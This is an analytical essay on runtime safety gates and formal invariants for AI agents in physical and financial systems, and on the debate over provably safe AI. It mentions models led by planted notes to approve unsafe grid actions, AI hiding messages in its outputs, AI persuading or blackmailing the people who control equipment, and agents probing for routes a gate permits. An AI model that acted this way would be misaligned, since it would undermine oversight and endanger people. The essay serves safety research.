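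Another aircraft is harder to avoid than a mountain because it may turn. ACAS X, a family of systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to determine the positions from which each piece of advice prevents a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot complies within a few seconds. They found cases where the version of ACAS X then in development gave advice that conflicted with their theorem.

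For ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, researchers compressed a large table of advice into 45 small neural networks. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that these networks have certain desirable properties, but each property concerns a single piece of advice. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analyzed whole encounters. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight, so the earlier proofs did not establish an invariant that rules out collisions.

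Systems that only give advice also depend on people following it. On July 1, 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, an older system called TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. An air traffic controller who didn't know this told the first crew to descend, and they did. The aircraft collided and 71 people died.

Auto GCAS doesn't have this weakness, because it moves the controls itself. It would work the same way if an AI system were flying. When machine-learning agents flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights in 2023, however, the final safeguard was still the human safety pilots on board. DARPA, the Pentagon agency behind the tests, reported that the pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

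### Rules for driving

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that can gate any driving software. When one car follows another, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at c at most. If both cars are moving at 20 meters per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a, b and c equal to 3, 5 and 8 meters per second squared, the gap must be at least 31.6 meters. If the gap shrinks below that, the rear car has to brake.

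The proof is by induction over time. Similar rules cover lane changes and junctions. If every driver follows these rules, nobody collides. A car that follows them among careless drivers may still be hit, but it never causes the collision, as the rules define "cause".

The values of a, b and c are assumptions about the world. If the front car hits a parked truck and stops instantly, the last term of the formula disappears and the rear car needs 56.6 meters. With a gap of 31.6 meters, it hits the wreck at about 16 meters per second. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the kinds of behavior for which developers must make such assumptions, but lets them choose the numbers. Choosing cautious numbers for everything would make the car undrivable in traffic.

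RSS also takes the positions of other road users as given. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the accident as a side impact and pulled the car over as its fallback action, dragging her about 6 meters. Pulling over was safe only in the state the software had wrongly assumed.

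The strongest evidence for driverless cars is statistical. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This record is very good and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of c, but it doesn't prove that the next mile will be safe.

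### Power grids

Harm is fairly easy to define for an electricity network. It occurs when a line carries more than its rating, a generator operates outside its limits, or part of the network is cut off. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate that simulates each command from an AI agent on a model of the network and releases it only if the predicted state has none of these problems. The proof assumes that every command goes through the gate, that the equipment carries out only released commands, and that the model's predictions are exact.

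Rafy tested the gate on a standard 14-node network, with a random program proposing commands in place of a language model. In 500 simulated attacks, the program proposed 421 unsafe commands. The gate released none of them, and it made 95% of its decisions in 0.44 milliseconds or less. Rafy points out that this shows only that the gate follows its own rules, because the model it uses to check commands also determined which ones counted as unsafe.

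He then introduced errors into the model. When actual demand at each node differed from the measurements by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.63% of unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less than their ratings in the model, it accepted 30.09%. Engineers could prevent this second kind of mistake by using 80% of each rating as the limit, but only if they knew that the ratings were off by at most 20%. This would leave some capacity unused.

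The theorem also covers only the moment after a command. If demand rises an hour later, a line can overload without any command, so doing nothing is not a safe fallback. To maintain an invariant over time, the gate would have to keep enough reserve for every possible change in demand.

A gate may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated requests to feed more solar power into a local grid, all of them close to the voltage limit. When an attacker falsified data from the solar installations, a gate with a standard check for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A gate that also used independent meter readings approved only 3.1%, but it rejected 22% of the safe requests, though all of these would have brought the voltage within 1% of the limit.

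Xia also had Claude models make the decisions. They often checked the data against the independent meters without being told to, but a planted note or a mistake in the grid's records led them to approve unsafe actions. The enforced gate blocked nearly all of these. This is some of the most direct evidence on gating a language model in a physical system, although the grid was simulated.

Wrong network data has contributed to blackouts. On August 14, 2003, the software that estimated the state of the grid in the American Midwest produced unusable results because its data still showed a disconnected line in Indiana as working. Engineers fixed the error, but someone forgot to turn the software's automatic runs back on. That afternoon, a series of line failures left about 50 million people without power. The US-Canadian investigation listed the lack of a working estimate as one of the causes.

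AI already makes some decisions on real power grids. Swissgrid (2026), which runs Switzerland's transmission network, describes a tool that decides how much balancing energy the grid needs and activates it automatically. Operators regularly check the results. Wider use may need stronger assurance. In Britain, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with reinforcement learning. It says grid companies haven't adopted such methods because the methods lack safety guarantees. So far, the project has produced a coordination method that respects network limits and demonstrated that AI data centers can help stabilize the grid by varying their power use.

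Barrier functions are hard to apply directly to power grids. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) explains that many grid actions, such as disconnecting a line, are discrete and can be combined in a huge number of ways.

### Railway interlocking

A railway interlocking controls signals and points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. It lets a signal turn green only if the points along the route are in position and locked and no other train occupies or has reserved that route. The state consists mostly of yes-or-no facts, so the solvers that check circuits also work for interlockings. Gunnar Stålmarck, one of the inventors of k-induction, founded a company that verifies interlockings.

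Engineers have proved related train-control software correct. For the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, Matra Transport developed about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code and proved nearly 28,000 conditions for it. Later tests found no faults in that code.

Railways come closer than almost any other field to meeting all five conditions. Trains can't leave the track to get around a signal, their braking distances are well known, and stopping every train is usually safe. The weak point is detection, because a rule such as "no train may enter an occupied section" can hold in the computer's records while being broken on the track. In June 2009, a faulty track circuit near Fort Totten station in Washington failed to register a stopped train. The automatic control system treated the track as empty and let the next train hit the stopped one, killing nine people.

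### Access to cloud services

Cloud providers evaluate written policies to decide whether a program may read a file or delete a database, and these policies are exact. Amazon uses a solver to answer questions such as "can anyone outside the company read this folder?" for every possible request at once. By 2022 Amazon was running a billion solver queries a day, according to Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services. In 2024 Amazon replaced the engine that evaluates the policies with one verified in Dafny. Aleks Chakarov and colleagues report that services call it a billion times a second. Before the switch, they compared it with the old engine on 10¹⁵ real requests, because a proof could not show that their specification matched what customers relied on.

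Access control is a good place to gate AI agents because the state is observable, the system controls all access, and refusing a request is a safe fallback. OpenShell's policy prover, which compares an agent's permissions with a fixed boundary, takes advantage of all three. But a policy that grants a permission allows harmful uses of it as well as legitimate ones. In 2019 an attacker exploited a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One to get the firewall's credentials, then used them to copy the records of about 106 million people. Amazon's access system worked as specified, because the firewall's role had permission to read the files.

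### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money. In principle, it meets the conditions very well. Its state is public and exact, only its code can move its money, and if a check fails partway through a transaction, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. Daejun Park, Yi Zhang and Grigore Rosu verified the compiled code of the contract that takes deposits from people who want to help run the Ethereum blockchain. They found a bug, which the developers fixed before launch. The contract has since received tens of millions of ether, Ethereum's currency.

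Other contracts have lost large sums despite rules meant to prevent it. Euler, a lending service, required borrowers to keep enough collateral to cover their debts, and its functions checked this after actions that could break the rule. In 2022 the developers added a function that let users donate their deposits to Euler's reserve, but left out the check. In March 2023 an attacker borrowed heavily, donated so much collateral that his own account became insolvent, and used a second account to buy the remaining collateral at the discount Euler offered to anyone who cleared a bad debt. He took about 197 million dollars, most of which he later returned. The step test must cover every action, and Euler's developers had not applied it to the donation function.

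In October 2022, a trader on Mango Markets bought enough of Mango's own token to drive up its price, then borrowed about 110 million dollars against his holdings. The collateral rule held throughout, because every loan had enough collateral at the reported price. The contract's model treated that price as what the collateral would sell for, which was true only until somebody had a reason to manipulate the price.

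A contract can therefore enforce a spending cap on an AI agent just as it can on anyone else, because the cap depends only on the contract's own records. A rule that the agent must invest sensibly would depend on prices and intentions that the contract doesn't record.

### Supplying medicines

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on AI with mathematical safety guarantees through its Safeguarded AI program. In 2024 it offered ten teams 5.4 million pounds to find out where industry could use such guarantees. One result is ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, in which the company HASH reports on more than a hundred interviews with people who manage the supply of medicines. HASH also worked with researchers at the University of Oxford to translate supply processes into mathematical models.

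One proposed use is an AI system that reroutes refrigerated medicines before they get too warm. Its safety requirements vary widely in how well they suit a gate. "Never deliver a product that still needs an assessment after a temperature breach" works very well as an invariant, since a warehouse can hold the shipment until somebody completes the assessment. A gate cannot enforce the requirement to "always correctly detect" a breach, because detection depends on the thermometers. A third requirement, that rerouting meet the overall needs of patients and the business, can't be enforced until somebody decides how to weigh one hospital's shortage against another's.

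The interviews also raise doubts about the models. Planners routinely correct their software by hand because its forecasts are biased in some markets, the pandemic distorted the historical data, or the parameters don't match real operations. Many interviewees said they did not want full automation in the near term, although some companies are working toward supply chains that run with very little human intervention. HASH expects the first systems to assist people rather than act alone.

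### Robots that take instructions from AI

Language models and related systems now direct robots as well as software. Industrial safety standards already contain a rule that can gate these robots' movements. Under this rule, a robot arm must slow down as a person approaches, so that it can always stop before touching anyone. Applying the rule requires only distances, speeds and a stopping time, and it works whether a person or a neural network programmed the movement.

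A robot arm can do harm even if it keeps away from people. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The arm's movement may be identical in both cases, so a gate would need to detect the hand, determine that the water is hot and predict where it will splash. Someone would then have to write similar rules for knives, medicines and toddlers.

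Most designs therefore give the language model a limited role. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which the model sets goals every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. Their mathematical template treats the model's mistakes as a disturbance, but it assumes that large mistakes have a known, limited probability. They call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

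Engineers can also check AI-written control software before a robot runs it. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), a language model wrote control programs for three systems, including a ground robot and a chemical detector. Three formal tools checked a model extracted from each program and returned any failures for correction. All 15 runs passed within two or three rounds of correction. The check happens only once, before the program runs, so safety after that depends on the robot's surroundings behaving as the specification assumes.

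Commercial safety systems cover other parts of the problem. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics as a safety system for the whole robot, from sensors to software. NVIDIA says the hardware includes monitors for voltage, temperature and stalled computations. These detect a failing computer, but the hot water hazard can arise when the computer is working properly. The European Union will require conformity assessments for machines with "self-evolving behavior" from January 20, 2027, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the rules don't clearly define the requirements or describe how to certify such a machine.

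### The fields compared

The table gives a rough judgment for each field. "Partly" means the condition holds only for some harms, or only under assumptions that have failed in practice.

| Field | State observed | Model error bounded | Harm defined | Every effect gated | Fallback exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight into terrain | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, pull up |
| Midair collisions | yes | partly | yes | partly, pilots can disobey | yes, climb or descend |
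| Driving | partly | partly | yes, for collisions | yes | partly |
| Power grids | partly | partly | yes | partly, demand also changes | partly |
| Railways | yes, with working detectors | yes | yes | yes | yes, stop |
| Cloud access | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes, refuse |
| Smart contracts | partly, prices are external | yes, for the code | partly | yes | yes, cancel |
| Medicine supply | partly | no | partly | partly | partly |
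| Household robots | partly | no | no | yes | partly |
| Medical treatment | no | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Open-web tasks | partly | no | partly | yes, in an isolated browser | usually |
| Dealings with people | no | no | no | partly | partly |

In medicine, the first obstacle is that a gate can't observe everything that matters about a patient. The body converts codeine, a painkiller, into morphine, and in some people it does so unusually fast. Several children died after taking ordinary doses following tonsil surgery, and in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration issued its strongest warning against this use. A gate that checked each child's weight and dose would have approved the prescriptions, because the record didn't show how quickly the child converted codeine. Narrower gates still help. An infusion pump can enforce a maximum dose per hour, and an automatic insulin pump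 can stop when blood sugar is falling, though it has to stop early because insulin already in the body keeps working for hours.

On the open web, the first difficulty is bounding the model's error. An agent's browser can record everything on a page, but only the site's owner knows what the server will do after a click, and the owner can change it at any time. A button marked "Continue" may open the next page or start a yearly subscription. The gate can limit the damage if the agent pays with a card with a spending cap, since the bank's rules change much less often than the website's.

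Several conditions fail when an AI deals with people, and the most basic problem is that harm has no definition. Better instruments might one day measure what a customer believes or how upset she is, but they wouldn't determine when an agent that talks her out of canceling her insurance has gone from informing her to manipulating her.

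## Could such invariants be found for a general AI agent acting in the world?

A general AI agent might book a flight, pay a bill and answer a customer's complaint within a few minutes. A gate that kept all of this safe would need a good model of every activity, including dealings with people, and no good model of those exists. Some well-known researchers have nevertheless proposed mathematical guarantees for powerful AI systems of every kind. Others doubt that such guarantees can cover much beyond software.

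### The proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that operates only with a proof that its action meets a specification. A tamper-resistant chip would check the proof before a drone takes off or a DNA synthesizer starts. An AI system could write the program and the proof, but not the checker, and people would control the specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one (the paper mentions a checker written in 300 lines of Python), so nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof.

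They call this the only path to controllable AI of human-level ability and base the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a powerful hostile AI may well find a way to do it.

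This is correct for a computer that the axioms describe completely, though the proof may be too long to find. But suppose the axioms describe a laboratory's lock and leave out its night guard. The axioms allow a burglar to drill through the lock, so no proof exists that burglars stay out, even if the guard would stop all of them. The lack of a proof therefore doesn't show that the laboratory is insecure, because the axioms may omit something that protects it.

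*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader approach with three parts: a world model, a specification, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate these effects, so it may include some that never happen but must not omit any that can. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

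Nobody can model people precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviors and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. They also allow for errors in the model. If the model has a small chance of being wrong at each step, the risk grows with the number of steps, as it does with a fallible gate. One of their suggestions is to approve an agent for a limited period and move it to a safe mode if nobody can verify it for the next period.

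### Criticisms and replies

Doubts about such proofs are older than these papers. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a provably safe general AI would need an infeasible amount of computation. He added that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this kind of worry about physics by arguing that current physics is accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate.

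Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers verified that the software of the Mars lander Perseverance would not fail because of bugs, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions.

Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation may not even have a definition, since a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context. Even if someone proved a DNA synthesizer safe, a buyer would still need to know that the proof applied to their machine.

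Supporters replied that Dickson had misread them. Martinez Suñe, a verification researcher who now works on ARIA's program, pointed out that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark had never intended for a machine to determine which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the synthesizer would refuse all others. Proving that a synthesizer follows a list is far easier than proving that a sequence is safe. Dickson's reading did have some basis, though. The 2023 paper describes AI that makes only biochemical designs it can prove safe for humans, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

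Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly.

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, considers the approach suitable for fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but concedes that it is not suitable for chatbots. She does not present it as a solution to all AI risk. Hatfield-Dodds commented that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when they discuss feasibility and about advanced AI in general when they discuss importance. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the idea was less than a year old and funded projects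 were under way.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA was paying for such a demonstration. In the first thesis of its Safeguarded AI program, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned to put a "gatekeeper" around an AI system in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. The program had three parts, and each was to refute a skeptical claim:

- Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
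- An AI that provably met such a specification would not be competitive.
- Nobody would use one even if it existed.

The larger aim was international agreement to use the most advanced AI only behind such gates.

For the second part, ARIA planned to give one organization 18 million pounds for machine-learning research. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of October 1, 2025, with work to start in 2026. ARIA then abandoned the selection, and its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated November 28, gives Dalrymple's reasons. Each new frontier model had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

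The third part changed next, when the program dropped its planned second call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA had hoped to show that deploying AI behind a gate was much less risky than offering it as a general chat service. ARIA says progress had since disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role and Ammann became director.

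In the second *Safeguarded AI* thesis, from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gates has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software. The 18 million pounds go to tools for modeling and proof. ARIA has since announced 22 million pounds for eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents. In a further call, ARIA requires an outside team to attack each verified system, which can expose mistaken assumptions that a proof checker would accept.

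None of these reasons is a failed attempt to model a power grid or a supply chain. But ARIA canceled the stage that would have tested the idea on such systems, so Hatfield-Dodds's request remains unanswered for them. Ammann still hopes to apply the tools to energy, transport and medical devices as they mature. For now the program concentrates on software, where Dickson also expects verification to be useful.

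### Cheaper proofs

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help little with models and specifications before superintelligence. AI agents have since written the xv6 proof in about three months. Ammann expects AI to help with models and specifications too, by drafting models for experts to check and by finding cases where a specification has surprising consequences.

Proofs that take less effort to write can improve a model, because a failed proof may reveal a wrong assumption. The xv6 researchers found an error in the official processor model this way. But a failed proof won't reveal a mistake that makes the proof easier. If a warehouse's fire doors always close in the model, a proof about fires will be easier, and only someone who visits the warehouse will discover that a door is jammed. Leaving a requirement out of a specification also makes the theorem easier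 to prove.

Ammann accepts this in her second thesis. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications to the program, she says that getting these right for a real system is still hard.

### Coarse models

Much of Ammann's reply to Dickson depends on the difference between a sound model and an exact one. A model can correctly show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Similarly, she argues, we can show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking that none of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

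Even this coarse model could omit something. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a check that modeled the proteins without their sugars could miss these viruses. More generally, Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe anyone can build models of this kind that are sound and still permit anything useful.

Whether he is right depends on the guarantee. Suppose a bakery chain has an agent that buys its flour. In the coarsest sound model of a supplier, an order may arrive at any time or never. This model is enough to guarantee a spending cap, because money leaves only through the gate. But under this model no agent can guarantee that the bakeries never run out of flour, since any stock eventually runs out without deliveries.

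With a more specific model, the agent can guarantee that the bakeries never run out of flour. Suppose every order arrives in full within five days and the bakeries use at most 2 tonnes a day. The chain starts with 12 tonnes in stock, and each morning the agent orders enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders back up to 12. Everything on order arrives within five days, and six days of baking use at most 12 tonnes, so the flour never runs out. This guarantee depends on the assumption about deliveries, which a flood or a strike can falsify. Using two suppliers and assuming that at most one fails at a time is safer, but costs more.

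Giving advice is more like keeping flour in stock than capping payments, because its safety depends on how people respond. If the model includes every possible reaction to a message, some of those reactions are harmful, and a gate that must rule them out has to block every message. The gate can permit messages only if the model excludes some reactions, which requires evidence about how people respond.

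### Narrow interfaces

Designers can reduce the need for a world model by restricting what the agent may output. Ammann describes an extreme case, intended to stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers. The gate accepts a solution only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, so it conveys at most one bit. This could work for finding the cheapest delivery route, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, but not for writing a letter to a supplier, because more than one letter would be correct.

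Narrow interfaces vary widely in how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. With LeanGuard, agents completed slightly fewer tasks when its rules fit the work, but far fewer when it granted no permission to change anything. One of Ammann's commenters asked what share of economically valuable work could be done behind such gates. Under Dalrymple's first thesis, the share would not have to be large. In his simplified model, countries and companies would have reason to cooperate if gated AI offered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and the whole effort took less than 15 years.

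The model also shows why a company acting alone might refuse, since its competitors could take the other 95%. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a restricted tool is easy to turn into an agent, because anyone can ask it for the best next action, carry that out automatically and ask again. Omohundro proposes putting the gates on the equipment, so that a synthesizer or drone rejects an unsafe command whichever AI sends it. This prevents only the misuse of equipment that has a gate.

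### Harms that cross a boundary

Some of the worst harms do depend on particular equipment. Tegmark and Omohundro trace an attack with an engineered virus through the programs that design it, the machine that synthesizes its DNA and the drones that spread it. A gate at any of these stages could stop the attack. If the synthesizer may only make sequences on an approved list, its rule is as exact as a spending cap. But a board still has to judge the biology of each new sequence. It can make mistakes, and researchers have to wait for its decision.

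Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who control dangerous equipment, which is one reason they want hardware to enforce the rules. But someone must be able to change the rules, and an AI could try to influence that person too. Tegmark and Omohundro propose formal rules for changing rules, such as a required vote. Such rules can guarantee that a vote took place, but not that nobody misled the voters.

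When persuasion is itself the harm, the message affects people directly, with no machine in between. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful can depend on diverse facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. Measurable substitutes for harm may stop tracking it once an AI optimizes for them. Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Ammann offer a formal definition of manipulation that a gate could apply.

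### An agent that buys for a bakery chain

The bakery chain now lets its agent handle all purchasing: finding suppliers, negotiating by email, placing orders and paying invoices. For several of the owner's aims, a gate can enforce an exact rule forever, but each rule leaves a gap:

| Aim | Rule the gate can enforce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within budget | Payments plus unpaid orders never exceed the month's budget | The agent promises to buy more by email |
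| Pay only for goods received | Units paid for never exceed units ever delivered | A worker records a delivery that never came |
| Pay only real suppliers | Money goes only to accounts that two employees have confirmed | Both believe the same forged letter |
| Pay fair prices | No order costs over 10% more than the lowest of three quotes | The three suppliers agree to quote high |
| Avoid dependence on one supplier | No supplier gets more than 40% of the month's budget | Two suppliers buy from the same mill |

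The second rule counts all units ever delivered, rather than the stock in the warehouse, because that stock falls as the bakers use it, which would break the invariant without any payment. The last rule uses the month's budget, rather than the month's spending so far, because the first order of a month always makes up 100% of that spending.

The gap in the first row can be expensive. If the agent emails a supplier "we accept your offer of 800 tonnes", the chain may owe the money even though no payment has passed through the gate. The owner can tell suppliers in advance that only numbered orders from the ordering system are binding, and have the gate check those orders. A court might still side with a supplier who relied on the email. To rule that out, the owner would have to stop the agent from writing freely, which would also stop it from negotiating.

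Rules that are fine separately can also conflict. The bakeries need up to 2 tonnes of flour a day, or 60 tonnes in a 30-day month. If the month's budget is 40,000 dollars and the price rises above about 667 dollars a tonne, the agent can't both stay within the budget and keep enough flour for full demand. If it refuses to buy more in order to protect the budget, the flour runs out. The owner has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, or let the agent ask for more money while there is still flour left.

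Checking other aims requires judgment. For example, the agent should not reveal one supplier's confidential offer to another, but telling the second supplier "you'd have to go below 550" may reveal it without naming anyone. A delivery of organic flour may be ordinary flour with a false certificate. A language model or an employee can look for such problems, and the owner can estimate from past cases how often they miss one. The estimate applies to future cases only if they resemble the past ones.

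A program can only partly check whether an agent negotiates honestly. If the agent writes that another mill has offered 550 dollars, the program can look for the quote. But the statement may be true and still misleading if the quote was for a lower grade. If the agent writes that the chain is thinking of taking its business elsewhere, there may be no fact to check, because nobody at the chain has thought about it.

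Nobody knows how to write an invariant for the slowest effects. After two years of good results, the employees may no longer know the market well enough to notice a bad contract. If thousands of companies use similar agents that prefer suppliers with machine-readable catalogs, small mills may close. No single order causes these harms, so a gate has no particular order to block. A regulator could set a limit, such as a maximum market share for any mill, but the bakery's gate has access only to the bakery's own orders.

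### Guarantees for chosen harms

Most people in this debate would accept proofs against some harms, with testing, monitoring and human oversight for the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods, and Hatfield-Dodds says verification belongs in such a portfolio. Dickson wants AI companies to keep verifying their code. Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds.

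A mixed approach works better against accidents than against opponents. If the bakery's purchasing can go wrong in ten equally likely ways and proofs rule out nine, accidents fall by 90%. But a fraudster who finds the tenth way may steal as much as before, and so may an agent that keeps looking for a route the gate permits. Tegmark and Omohundro's insistence on proving everything makes more sense against such an opponent, but that requires a complete specification, which nobody has even for the bakery.

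The safeguards can also fail together. If the same forgeries fool both a judge and an employee, the second check adds no protection. The gate may rely on the same supplier records as the judge and the employee, and a false record could then make all three fail.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that monitoring would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee, but a monitor can check the assumptions that a proof depends on. If the flour guarantee assumes delivery within five days, a monitor can raise the alarm on the sixth, when there may be just enough time to buy flour elsewhere. This works only if the warning comes early enough to act on, and only for an assumption that someone has written down and can observe; a monitor for deliveries would not detect that the employees had stopped reading contracts.

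A commenter on Ammann's reply suggested that "guaranteed" is the wrong word for one imperfect layer among several. The word could affect safety, because an owner who hears that the purchasing agent is guaranteed safe may cut the staff who review its emails, although the proofs cover only payments and orders. To avoid this, the chain would have to publish a list of the harms the proofs cover alongside those they don't, and keep paying people to deal with the uncovered ones.
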